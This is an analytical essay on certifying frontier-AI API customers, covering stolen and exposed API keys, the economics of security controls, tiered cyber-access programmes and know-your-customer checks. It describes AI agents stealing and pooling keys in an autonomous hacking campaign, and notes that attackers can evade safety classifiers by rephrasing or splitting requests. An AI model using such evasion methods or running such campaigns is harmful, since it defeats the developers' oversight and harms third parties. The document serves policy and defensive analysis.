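# Certifying the API customers of frontier AI developers: requirements, rewards and penalties for secure use

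## Why an API customer's security matters to others

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Anyone can use one of these models through a chat window, but a business can also connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An API customer may be a bank, a hospital or a single programmer. Some customers use the model only for their own work, while others build it into a product whose end users have no contract with the frontier developer.

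Certifying API customers means deciding whether each one meets a stated standard of security and acceptable use, and making access to the models (or some other benefit) depend on the result. The developer or an outside body can make that decision. The worry behind certification is that a customer who leaves a password exposed will let strangers use the models, however carefully the developer guards them. Whether this justifies a scheme of checks, rewards and penalties depends on who is harmed when strangers get in, and on whether customers would fix the problem anyway.

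### How access works

A customer opens an account with the developer, adds a means of payment and creates an API key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. The developer's servers check the key, run the model on the text in the request, return the answer and charge the account by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Nothing in this exchange identifies a person, so unless the customer restricts the key, anyone who holds it can spend the customer's money and use every model the account can reach, from any country. Okta, a company that sells login software, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others let customers cap the spending on a key, and that some keys can be set to work only from an approved list of internet addresses.

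Developers also tend to log requests and answers so that their staff can investigate abuse. *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (Center for American Progress, 2024) compared developers' published policies and found that some kept the text for 30 days and others for as long as they judged reasonably necessary. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer stores nothing, which protects the customer's secrets but leaves staff without a log to investigate.

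Other companies may handle a customer's request before it reaches the model, and a careless one can expose the customer's secrets. OpenRouter, for example, runs a gateway that lets a programmer reach many models with one key. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), by November 2026 attackers had stolen customers' prompts from three of the companies that run models behind such gateways, and OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) from its list of those eligible for zero data retention.

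End users may depend on an API customer to pass reports of harmful output to the model's developer. Snap built a chatbot called My AI into Snapchat using OpenAI's technology. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) found that Snapchat users could report a harmful answer in the app only to Snapchat. OpenAI would learn of it if Snapchat passed the report on, or if the user sought out a form on OpenAI's own website.

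### Theft, misuse and insecure products

Things go wrong along this chain in three different ways, and a certification scheme has to treat them differently.

Someone may steal the customer's access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who opened his bill in April and found $25,000 of usage he had never authorised.

A customer with legitimate access, or one of its end users, can also use that access to do harm. CyberScoop lists several such cases from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In one, a group of Chinese undergraduates used Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software).

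Finally, a well-meaning customer may sell an insecure product that harms its own users. OpenCode Console stores its users' keys for several AI developers in one place. Attackers broke into it on 16 October 2026, and users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Many of those users were API customers themselves, so a single insecure product led to a theft from each of them.

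The developer is best placed to detect misuse because harmful requests pass through its servers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations it disrupted up to August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Both cover only the misuse Anthropic caught. The developer sees less when people use its model through a customer's product. If ten thousand end users share one customer's key, the developer sees one account with mixed traffic, and only the customer can identify or block the user who sent a harmful request.

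The developer sees much less when a key is stolen. It can notice a sudden jump in volume, and Okta reports that some AI companies now log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse. But a stolen key is still valid, and Auth0, a login service that Okta owns, warns that thieves often use stolen keys in ways that mimic normal traffic. The developer also cannot see the infected laptop or carelessly built web page that leaked the key, and only the customer can fix those.

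The developer's logs may not show that a customer's product is insecure. If a customer keeps its users' medical questions in an unprotected database, an intruder can copy them all without sending the model a request. Only the customer can prevent this, and the developer can find out whether the database is safe only by asking the customer or sending someone to inspect it.

### How many credentials thieves have taken, and how

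Security researchers call the theft of AI access "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. Since then, several groups have tried to measure the supply of stolen or exposed API keys. They looked in different places and counted different things, so their figures can't be added together.

The most careful count of exposed keys comes from *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), which used a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million popular websites. The researchers scanned everything a visitor's browser downloads, then tested each candidate key with a harmless request to the service that had issued it. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 still worked, and these appeared on 256 sites. The true number of working AI keys exposed on websites must be higher, because the scan covered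 only landing pages and OpenAI was the only specialist AI company among the 14 services whose keys the researchers tested.

An attacker could get these keys without breaking in. Across all 14 services, 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to the browser. Of those, 62% were in bundles, files that a build tool assembles shortly before the site goes live. A programmer who checks only the original source code can miss a key that the build tool has copied into the public version. For OpenAI, 24% of the distinct keys were in material that a site had loaded from another company.

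The researchers then wrote to the owners, and within two weeks the number of exposed OpenAI keys fell from 153 to 44. Many owners, however, took the key off the page without cancelling it, so it still works for anyone who saved a copy. Across all the services, site owners removed about half of the exposed keys in those two weeks but cancelled only about a quarter. The quick response suggests that many of these customers had never checked for exposed keys, not that they had considered security measures and decided against them. A warning or a checklist would help these customers without any reward.

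A much larger number comes from GitHub, the site where programmers store and publish code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code that people made public there during 2025, up 81% on the year before, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This figure should be discounted somewhat, because GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, and its "AI services" include search tools, agent builders and other suppliers as well as the companies that train models. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) also cautions that a key's inclusion in a vendor's count does not show that it was live or that anyone exploited it. In the website study, fewer than one in five of the well-formed OpenAI keys still worked. However, more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid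 in 2022 were still valid when it retested them in January 2026.

Criminals also steal login data from computers infected with infostealers, malicious software that copies passwords and other credentials. The infection often happens when the owner installs a doctored copy of a popular game. Okta examined one batch of such data from 5,871 machines, which criminals gave away on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid offers. Okta found 561 distinct login tokens for Anthropic, from 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor the second check by phone. The batch also contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Groq, a company that runs models for others.

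Okta says most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this is a generous reading because it relies on counting Google's general login, which also covers email and Google's other services. Anthropic's tokens turned up on about 7% of the machines. These figures come from a single free sample that was small by the standards of the trade.

Finally, some attackers deliberately break into customers' accounts. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises several cases that Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response arm, handled in 2026. The intruder usually began with a stolen credential for the victim's cloud account and used it to work towards the AI service. One group collected keys from public code and tried each with a request too small to set off the victim's alarms. In the worst case, a thief made more than 500,000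 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The thief was supplying a resale service called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for what would cost $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller. Techzine, citing Google's researchers, reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled during 2026, which suggests that demand is growing.

### Who bears the loss

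A bill of $1 million lands on the customer, and a customer who fears one has every reason to cap its keys. If that were all, developers could leave security to their customers' self-interest. (Where a developer cancels the fraudulent charges out of kindness, the loss moves to the developer and the customer has less reason to be careful.)

Thieves also use stolen access against third parties. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool sold in criminal forums. Amazon described a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026, in which AI agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, stole their keys, checked them and pooled them to pay for more searching. The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had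 not necessarily breached all of them (Cybernews, *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*). Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, describes a ten-day campaign run mostly at its victims' expense. Kirk adds that investigators have a harder time identifying an attacker who works through somebody else's account.

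A customer's security matters more when its API key gives access to a more powerful model, and some customers can use models that the public cannot. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of testers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from information that had leaked earlier. According to these reports, nobody used the model for an attack, and Anthropic saw no sign that its own systems were affected. The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not a customer, but the credentials of a customer's employees could expose a restricted model in the same way.

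None of these sources estimates the harm to outsiders in dollars, so any comparison with the customer's own loss is a guess. A hypothetical example can still show how the comparison works.

### The example firm and its $40,000 gap

A hypothetical software company with 40 staff, whose figures here are all invented, spends $300,000 a year on a frontier developer's API. It owns $2 million in assets and would have to spend $100,000 to switch to another supplier. It has a 4% chance of a serious breach each year. Good security controls would cost $60,000 a year and cut that chance to 2%. A breach would cost the company $1 million and other people $4 million.

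Multiplying each loss by its yearly chance gives the expected loss, the average that one would see over many such firms or many years.

| Expected loss per year | Without controls | With controls | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the firm | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| To others | $160,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| To everyone together | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

For society as a whole the controls are a good buy, since they save $100,000 and cost $60,000. The firm sees only its own row. It would pay $60,000 to save $20,000, so it declines, and it is $40,000 a year short of a reason to accept. (Society's net gain also happens to be $40,000. That is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.)

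The firm is making a reasonable financial decision. Even perfect controls that removed the entire 4% risk would save it only $40,000 a year, so it would turn those down too at a price of $60,000. Warning the manager about the risk won't help if the manager has already done this calculation correctly, whereas the website owners removed their keys as soon as someone alerted them.

The result depends on how well the controls work. Suppose they cut the chance of a breach only from 4% to 3%. Society would then spend $60,000 to save $50,000, and the firm would be right to refuse the controls, for society's sake as well as its own. To break even, the controls must cut the chance of a breach by 1.2 percentage points. A scheme that forces customers to buy controls which do little is therefore worse than no scheme, so its designers need evidence that its requirements prevent breaches. The result depends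 just as much on the harm to others. If that harm were less than $2 million per breach, the controls would again cost more than they save.

The people at risk do not know that the firm exists, let alone that its keys might one day be used in an attack on them. They therefore cannot offer to pay the firm to protect them, even though they stand to save $80,000 a year and would still come out ahead if they paid $50,000. The developer is much better placed to act, because it already has a contract with the firm and can write conditions into it.

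For some years developers made little use of that position. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded in February 2024 that safety requirements for companies deploying models through an API were "almost nonexistent". Microsoft was a partial exception because it required a content filter in its Azure OpenAI Service. Six months later the think tank reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the changes it had recommended. The two reviews show that contracts at the time left the gap open, though they dealt more with filters, reporting and the enforcement of usage rules than with how customers store their keys, and the market has since changed a good deal.

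Rewards, penalties and liability are three ways to close the gap. A developer could offer certified customers a benefit worth at least $40,000 a year to the firm, or make going without the controls at least $40,000 a year more expensive. A legislature or a court could instead make the firm pay part of what a breach costs other people, so that it takes their losses into account. The firm's finances limit each approach. A court cannot collect more than the $2 million the firm owns, and a developer will lose the customer once the burden it imposes outweighs the $100,000 cost of leaving.

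## Deciding which customers and uses need certification

The example firm's controls are worth their price only because a breach would harm other people so much. A scheme's designers therefore need to decide whom to cover before they set requirements. They could certify every customer, only those whose spending or usage passes some level, or only those who want a capability that would be dangerous if misused. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built their cybersecurity programmes around the third option, which has the strongest case but leaves a good deal uncovered.

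### Everyone, large accounts or dangerous capabilities

Certifying every customer is a simple rule that nobody could escape by keeping an account small. Small accounts matter because thieves take whatever API keys they find, and a key from a hobby project works as well as one from a bank. The rule would also cover customers who never ask for anything dangerous but whose products are insecure.

Certifying every customer would be expensive. The example firm's $60,000 of controls would cost a fifth as much as its API bill, but for a programmer who spends $600 a year, the same controls would cost a hundred times the bill. Reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which explains how security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, gives a review target of two days for the least demanding level of access and two weeks for the next. It warns that the two-week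 reviews are running late because of high demand, even though only people who do security work have a reason to apply. If the same reviewers had to judge every customer, they would probably end up accepting a ticked box, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the certificate. A developer can still impose cheap precautions on everyone, such as keys that expire or a default spending cap, without certifying anybody.

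A spending threshold would exempt hobbyists and focus certification on large accounts, which are more likely to serve many end users whom the developer cannot see. The developer already has the billing figures needed to apply it. If a scheme must have a threshold, it would be better to base it on how much an account is able to spend than on how much it spent last month, because past spending is a poor guide to future harm. The thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours needed an uncapped key, but the victim's account did not need a history of heavy use.

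Customers can also avoid a spending threshold by splitting their use between accounts. A threshold of $250,000 a year would cover the example firm, which spends $300,000, but not if the firm put $150,000 through each of two accounts. A threshold could also miss some of the most dangerous work, which needs few requests. A criminal who wants help with one exploit may spend less in a year than a law firm spends in a day on summarising contracts.

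A rule based on capability applies to customers according to what they could do with the model. This can work better. Suppose that $3 million of the $4 million in harm to others arises only if the example firm has access to a model that will write exploits. Without that access, a breach costs the firm $1 million and other people $1 million, so cutting the yearly chance from 4% to 2% saves $40,000, which is less than the controls cost. With the access, the same controls save $100,000, as before. The controls are therefore worth buying only if the firm wants the dangerous capability, and a capability-based scheme would cover the firm only in that case.

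Toh and Jain (2026) defend a general version of this rule in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, arguing that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm. They warn both against giving everyone each new capability and against restricting harmless systems out of fear of the most powerful ones. Under their proposal, anyone could use a modest teaching model anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems. A developer could not avoid the stricter conditions by declaring a powerful system educational, because the system's capability would override its declared purpose. Toh and Jain have not tested their framework, so it supports the reasoning behind the rule but does not show that anyone can apply it well.

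A capability rule is hard to apply well because so much security work is dual-use, serving both defence and attack. A security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker needs the same exploit to break in. The rule also misses the harm that people do with ordinary access. The hacking tool that ran on stolen keys needed no special permission from a developer. The rule would not have covered OpenCode Console either, because it endangered its users through how it stored their keys rather than through what its models could do.

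### Differential access for defenders

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out how a developer might apply a capability rule in cybersecurity. It complained that developers tended to ask how criminals could misuse a capability but not which defenders could make good use of it. If developers refuse everyone, attackers may still get similar capabilities from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), steal them or build their own. Defenders who obeyed the rules would then face those attackers with weaker tools.

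The institute's remedy was "differential access", in which a developer shapes access to a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes access, perhaps by publishing the model or paying useful defenders to adopt it. For medium-risk capabilities, it manages access by checking customers' identities and controlling which functions each can use. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give many people the offensive power of a state, it denies access by default and makes exceptions for a select few.

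The choice also depends on the defender. The institute would have developers judge how securely an organisation can handle the model and how much harm an attack on that organisation would cause. Developers would generally require more mature security as models become more capable. These two criteria can conflict. An attack on a small hospital could put lives at risk, but the hospital may have no staff who can secure a powerful model. The institute treated such organisations as a separate group. This is sensible because a scheme that admits only well-defended applicants will help the organisations that need it least.

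Its scheme for security researchers would authorise a large number of "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that others can fix them. They would get wider access to dual-use capabilities such as exploit generation and use it to improve open-source software, while the developer built technical systems to manage and monitor their activity. Under another scheme in the same proposal, a developer or government would keep the strongest system to itself and use it to run simulated attacks for organisations that want their defences tested. Certification matters less there because the customer receives a list of weaknesses and never uses the model directly. But the number of organisations that get help depends on how many tests the operator can run.

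### From identity checks to tiers

One of the first steps was OpenAI's Verified Organization check, introduced in April 2025. Someone had to show a government identity document before their organisation could use certain advanced models through the API. OpenAI learned who was asking for access, but little about what the organisation wanted to do or how it stored its API keys.

OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave approved defenders fewer refusals. By April its participants included Bank of America, Cloudflare and Cisco as well as specialist security companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that advanced capabilities should be broadly available to defenders, with more access for those who earn more trust and accept stronger safeguards. OpenAI illustrated the difference between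 default and verified access with a request for an exploit of a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, its GPT-5.5 model refused and offered harmless help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. For a verified user, the same model produced a vulnerable test server and code to attack it.

Anthropic instead began with a list of organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several others would use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Over 40 other organisations also got access. In June the company added about 150 more, from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This approach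 was close to the institute's idea of refusing access by default and admitting those whose failure would hurt the most people.

A hand-picked list of customers could not last. In the same June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, restricting access to one company's model gives defenders some time to fix their software, and legitimate defenders lose part of that time while they wait for access.

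Anthropic already ran a second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications from professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards kept interrupting. It was originally a single free scheme for the Opus and Sonnet models, which are separate lines from Mythos. For about six months, Anthropic therefore applied two scope rules at once. It admitted organisations to its strongest model according to how much depended on their software, and it relaxed the safeguards on its other models for people who could show that they did security work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised that vetted applicants would get Mythos-class models too.

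OpenAI reorganised its own programme that month. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that on 10 August the company added two access tiers, Blue and Red, to Daybreak, the set of cybersecurity products it launched in May. Each tier gives customers who pass a given set of checks a particular level of capability and safeguards. OpenAI described Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so the tiers continued the earlier scheme under another name.

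On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the original verification programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These are the company's own figures, from a survey that drew on 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Fewer than half of the organisations disclosed how many flaws they had patched, and unpatched flaws still endanger people. Even so, the large number of flaws found suggests that keeping competent defenders out does real harm.

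### The two systems side by side

By the end of November 2026 the two companies offered the following tiers. Red teams look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, and penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break in.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Models | Cap on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, building tools that detect attacks, confirming and ranking flaws | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards | No default limit; individual approval covers one person |
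| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | As for Defense Access | 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | As for Defense Access | 25 |
| OpenAI: Standard | No application needed | Secure coding, code review, patching and general defence | General models with standard safeguards; no cyber models | None stated |
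| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, ranking flaws, checking patches | Fewer refusals on older general models, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses only, with a few individual exceptions | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled research into flaws | Fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | None stated |

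Anthropic and OpenAI don't require certification for ordinary security work. A customer can use Claude to review code or patch a known flaw without applying, and OpenAI allows similar work under its standard safeguards. Customers need certification only for work that the standard safeguards would otherwise interrupt. This keeps the number of applicants down, but a customer can handle a lot of sensitive data without ever being reviewed.

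Anthropic gives all three of its tiers the same models and changes the safeguards around them. OpenAI changes both, since some models are available only under Red. Blue also does less on newer models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI extends this only to Blue users whose organisation also has approval for Red. On GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue makes no difference and the customer needs Red itself. So a Blue customer without Red approval who only upgraded to a newer model would return to standard safeguards. If newer models are more dangerous, a capability rule should work this way. It also means customers can't treat an approval as permanent, and a developer has to review its boundaries at every release.

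OpenAI has also restricted which tiers individuals can apply for. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though some still had access by exception. An independent researcher can therefore get malware analysis from either company but has no normal route to the upper tiers, however good their record.

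Anthropic caps the number of people who can have the special access, and every organisation administrator in the API console counts towards the cap. If a customer goes over the limit, all of its workspaces (separate areas within an account) lose the access until the number comes down. Only members of the team named in the customer's application may join. The example firm has 40 staff, so it would be within the cap of 75, but under Specialized Access it would have to leave at least 15 people out. A cap reduces the number of laptops from which a thief could steal access and makes it easier to work out who did what. It does not limit the damage a thief could do from any one laptop, because one person with an automated program can send many requests.

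Anthropic and OpenAI can certify parts of a business to different levels. Anthropic's API and enterprise customers can assign a tier to one workspace or job role, and OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. A bank can therefore give its ten penetration testers access without relaxing the safeguards for thousands of clerks. On Anthropic's smaller Team plan, the tier applies to every user, so even a small firm has good reason to choose a plan that lets it separate users. Approval for internal work does not by itself allow a customer to serve its own clients.

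Some applicants fail even if their security is good. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's business, the laws it operates under, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it works with the US government to review every new applicant, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. All three tiers prohibit certain acts, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

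### What Anthropic's test of its tiers found

Anthropic tested whether its safeguards differ in practice from tier to tier. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 10 challenges five times under each set of safeguards.

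| Safeguards | Attempts that met a block | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat reports a 67.6% success rate without safeguards, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. Classifiers are programs that read requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous. On these challenges, Anthropic's classifiers stopped an ordinary customer completely, stopped a defensive customer most of the time, and did not hinder an approved red team. The 16 failures under Red Team Access were due to the model's limits.

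The result is encouraging about the lower tiers, but the sample is small. Five attempts at the same challenge are likely to be similar, so the test is closer to 10 independent observations than 50. All four successes under Defense Access could have come from a single challenge that the classifiers failed to recognise. The published totals also don't show how hard anyone tried to get round the safeguards. An attacker can rephrase a request or split it into innocent-looking pieces, so the score from a fixed set of challenges may overstate how well the safeguards would work against such a person.

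These numbers also don't show whether the safeguards let legitimate work through. The challenges are attacks, so Anthropic wanted a high rate of blocking under Defense Access. A hospital's security team would care more about how often the classifiers interrupt its analysis of real malware. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work while it refines the system. Measuring how often this happens would require a second test made up of defensive tasks.

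Above all, a test of a model cannot show anything about the people Anthropic admits. A dishonest employee at an approved company, or a thief with that employee's login, would have met no blocks on these challenges. Red Team Access still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but the test did not trigger those blocks. Once an organisation reaches that tier, protection against multistage attacks depends mainly on whether Anthropic chose the right customer, whether the customer guards its access, and how quickly anyone notices misuse. An approved account also becomes more valuable to thieves as the safeguards on other accounts improve.

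When OpenAI launched Blue and Red, it published how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Red. Compliance rose so little under Blue because OpenAI removes the outer filters for Blue customers but the model itself still refuses. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

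The 8% figure for Anthropic's Defense Access and the 2% figure for OpenAI's Blue don't show that Defense Access is looser, because the two companies used different tasks and measured different outcomes. OpenAI measured whether a model would answer a request, while Anthropic measured whether a model finished an operation. Both companies' figures do show a large jump between the defensive tier and the offensive one. A mistaken approval for the offensive tier would do the most damage, so it makes sense to spend most of the reviewers' time on those applications.

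### Who sets the boundary, and where it has not reached

In both systems, the company that sells the model also decides who may use it fully. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* argued in June that such programmes were creating a new centre of power, because access to models now affects which security companies can compete. The worry is fair, because Anthropic sells its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, and an applicant with a rival product must ask Anthropic for full use of its models. Nothing in the published rules suggests that either company has refused an applicant for being a competitor, but an applicant refused for that reason would have trouble proving it.

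Toh and Jain would rather have an independent body define the tiers and certify which system belongs in each. They argue that developers can act quickly but nobody verifies their choices, while legislatures have the authority but are slow and set coarse thresholds. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. The main argument for leaving the decision with developers for now is speed. OpenAI's boundary between Blue and Red shifted across three successive versions of one model line, and an outside body would have to keep up with such changes.

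These tiers also cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on for every customer in the Cyber Verification Program, so a laboratory with Red Team Access gets no extra help with research on viruses. Axios reports that, for the public, Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocks some high-risk biology requests and passes the user to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Biologists face the same dual-use problem as security researchers, and a capability rule could in principle cover biologists too.

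However, the cyber tiers would not transfer easily to biology, because they depend on authorisation. A penetration tester may attack a bank's network because the bank has agreed to it, and a reviewer can ask to see the agreement. A virus has no owner who can consent, so a biology programme would need other proof that the work is legitimate, perhaps approval from a laboratory's safety committee. It also could not assume that a harmful result would be as quick to repair as a software flaw.

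Google is involved in both companies' customer base, but neither company's tiers apply to Google's own models. It was a launch partner in Glasswing, and its cloud service is one of the routes by which approved customers reach Claude. But an approval from Anthropic changes the safeguards only on Anthropic's models, just as Daybreak changes them only on OpenAI's. A security firm that uses several developers' models must therefore satisfy each developer separately, even when they ask about the same people and computers.

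## Checking who the customer is and what it will do

A developer needs to know who a customer is and what it wants the model for before assessing how well it guards its API keys. Confirming the customer's identity lets the developer ban or report it if the model is misused, and a credible purpose gives the developer some reason to expect proper use. Banks call these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and AI developers have borrowed much of the method.

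### What banks learned

US law requires banks to identify their customers, find out who owns and controls any that are companies, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models. These providers would check any customer whose project used nearly as much computing as the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because only a handful of projects were that large.

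There are far more API customers, so the same checks would cost much more in total. Egan and Heim also left out the computing that runs a finished model, which is what an API customer pays for. They warned that chip providers would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, because cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data and some make it technically impossible for themselves to look. But a frontier developer's servers process the text of every request, so the developer can compare what a customer does with what the customer said it would do, although its staff have less to compare under zero data retention.

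The banks' experience suggests that KYC could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is more than 170 times the 2024 budget of the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules. These totals cover far more than checking identities, and we can't tell from them whether the money was well spent without a measure of the crime prevented. But they show that most of the cost of KYC falls on the companies doing the checking, which will pass some of it on to customers.

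Most banks also failed to comply with the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, while regulators were not enforcing them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, and customers responded by becoming more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring that Congress has since made a crime. An API customer that splits its spending between accounts to stay under a threshold is doing the same thing. Other bank customers hid behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business.

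In their account of the banks, Egan and Heim do not count the honest customers turned away, though such refusals have been a familiar complaint about bank KYC for years. When checking a whole class of customers costs more than the class brings in, as with some money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones, a bank may close their accounts. A developer who faced penalties for admitting the wrong customers but not for refusing honest ones would have the same incentive to turn customers away.

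### Identity and authority

Anthropic has published the requirements for its Cyber Verification Program in enough detail to serve as an example. The first step is to establish that the organisation exists, so Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number, which a reviewer can compare with a public register. This catches invented companies, but not a real company that a criminal registered last month. Egan and Heim would also ask for the names of the directors and of everyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. They point out that companies already keep this information for their banks. Anthropic's list of what applicants should have ready doesn't include owners, but it should for the offensive tiers, given the trouble that shell companies have caused banks.

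The next step is to identify the person applying. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie taken with a phone. It rejects photocopies, digital identity cards, student cards and temporary paper documents. The selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, because the thief would have to look like its owner.

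IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that when OpenAI launched its Verified Organization check, the identity document had to come from a supported country and could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, which is enough for a consultant with several clients but would hinder somebody who wants hundreds of accounts. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the procedure a "baby step" and noted that criminals can hijack a computer that is already logged in, in which case the developer has checked the victim's identity and not the criminal's.

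Identity checks also create a new collection of sensitive documents. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says the images are held by Persona, the firm that runs the checks, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but keeps no copies and does not train models on them. This answers the worry about other uses, but someone could still break into Persona, so a developer should ask for documents only where the access is dangerous enough to justify keeping them.

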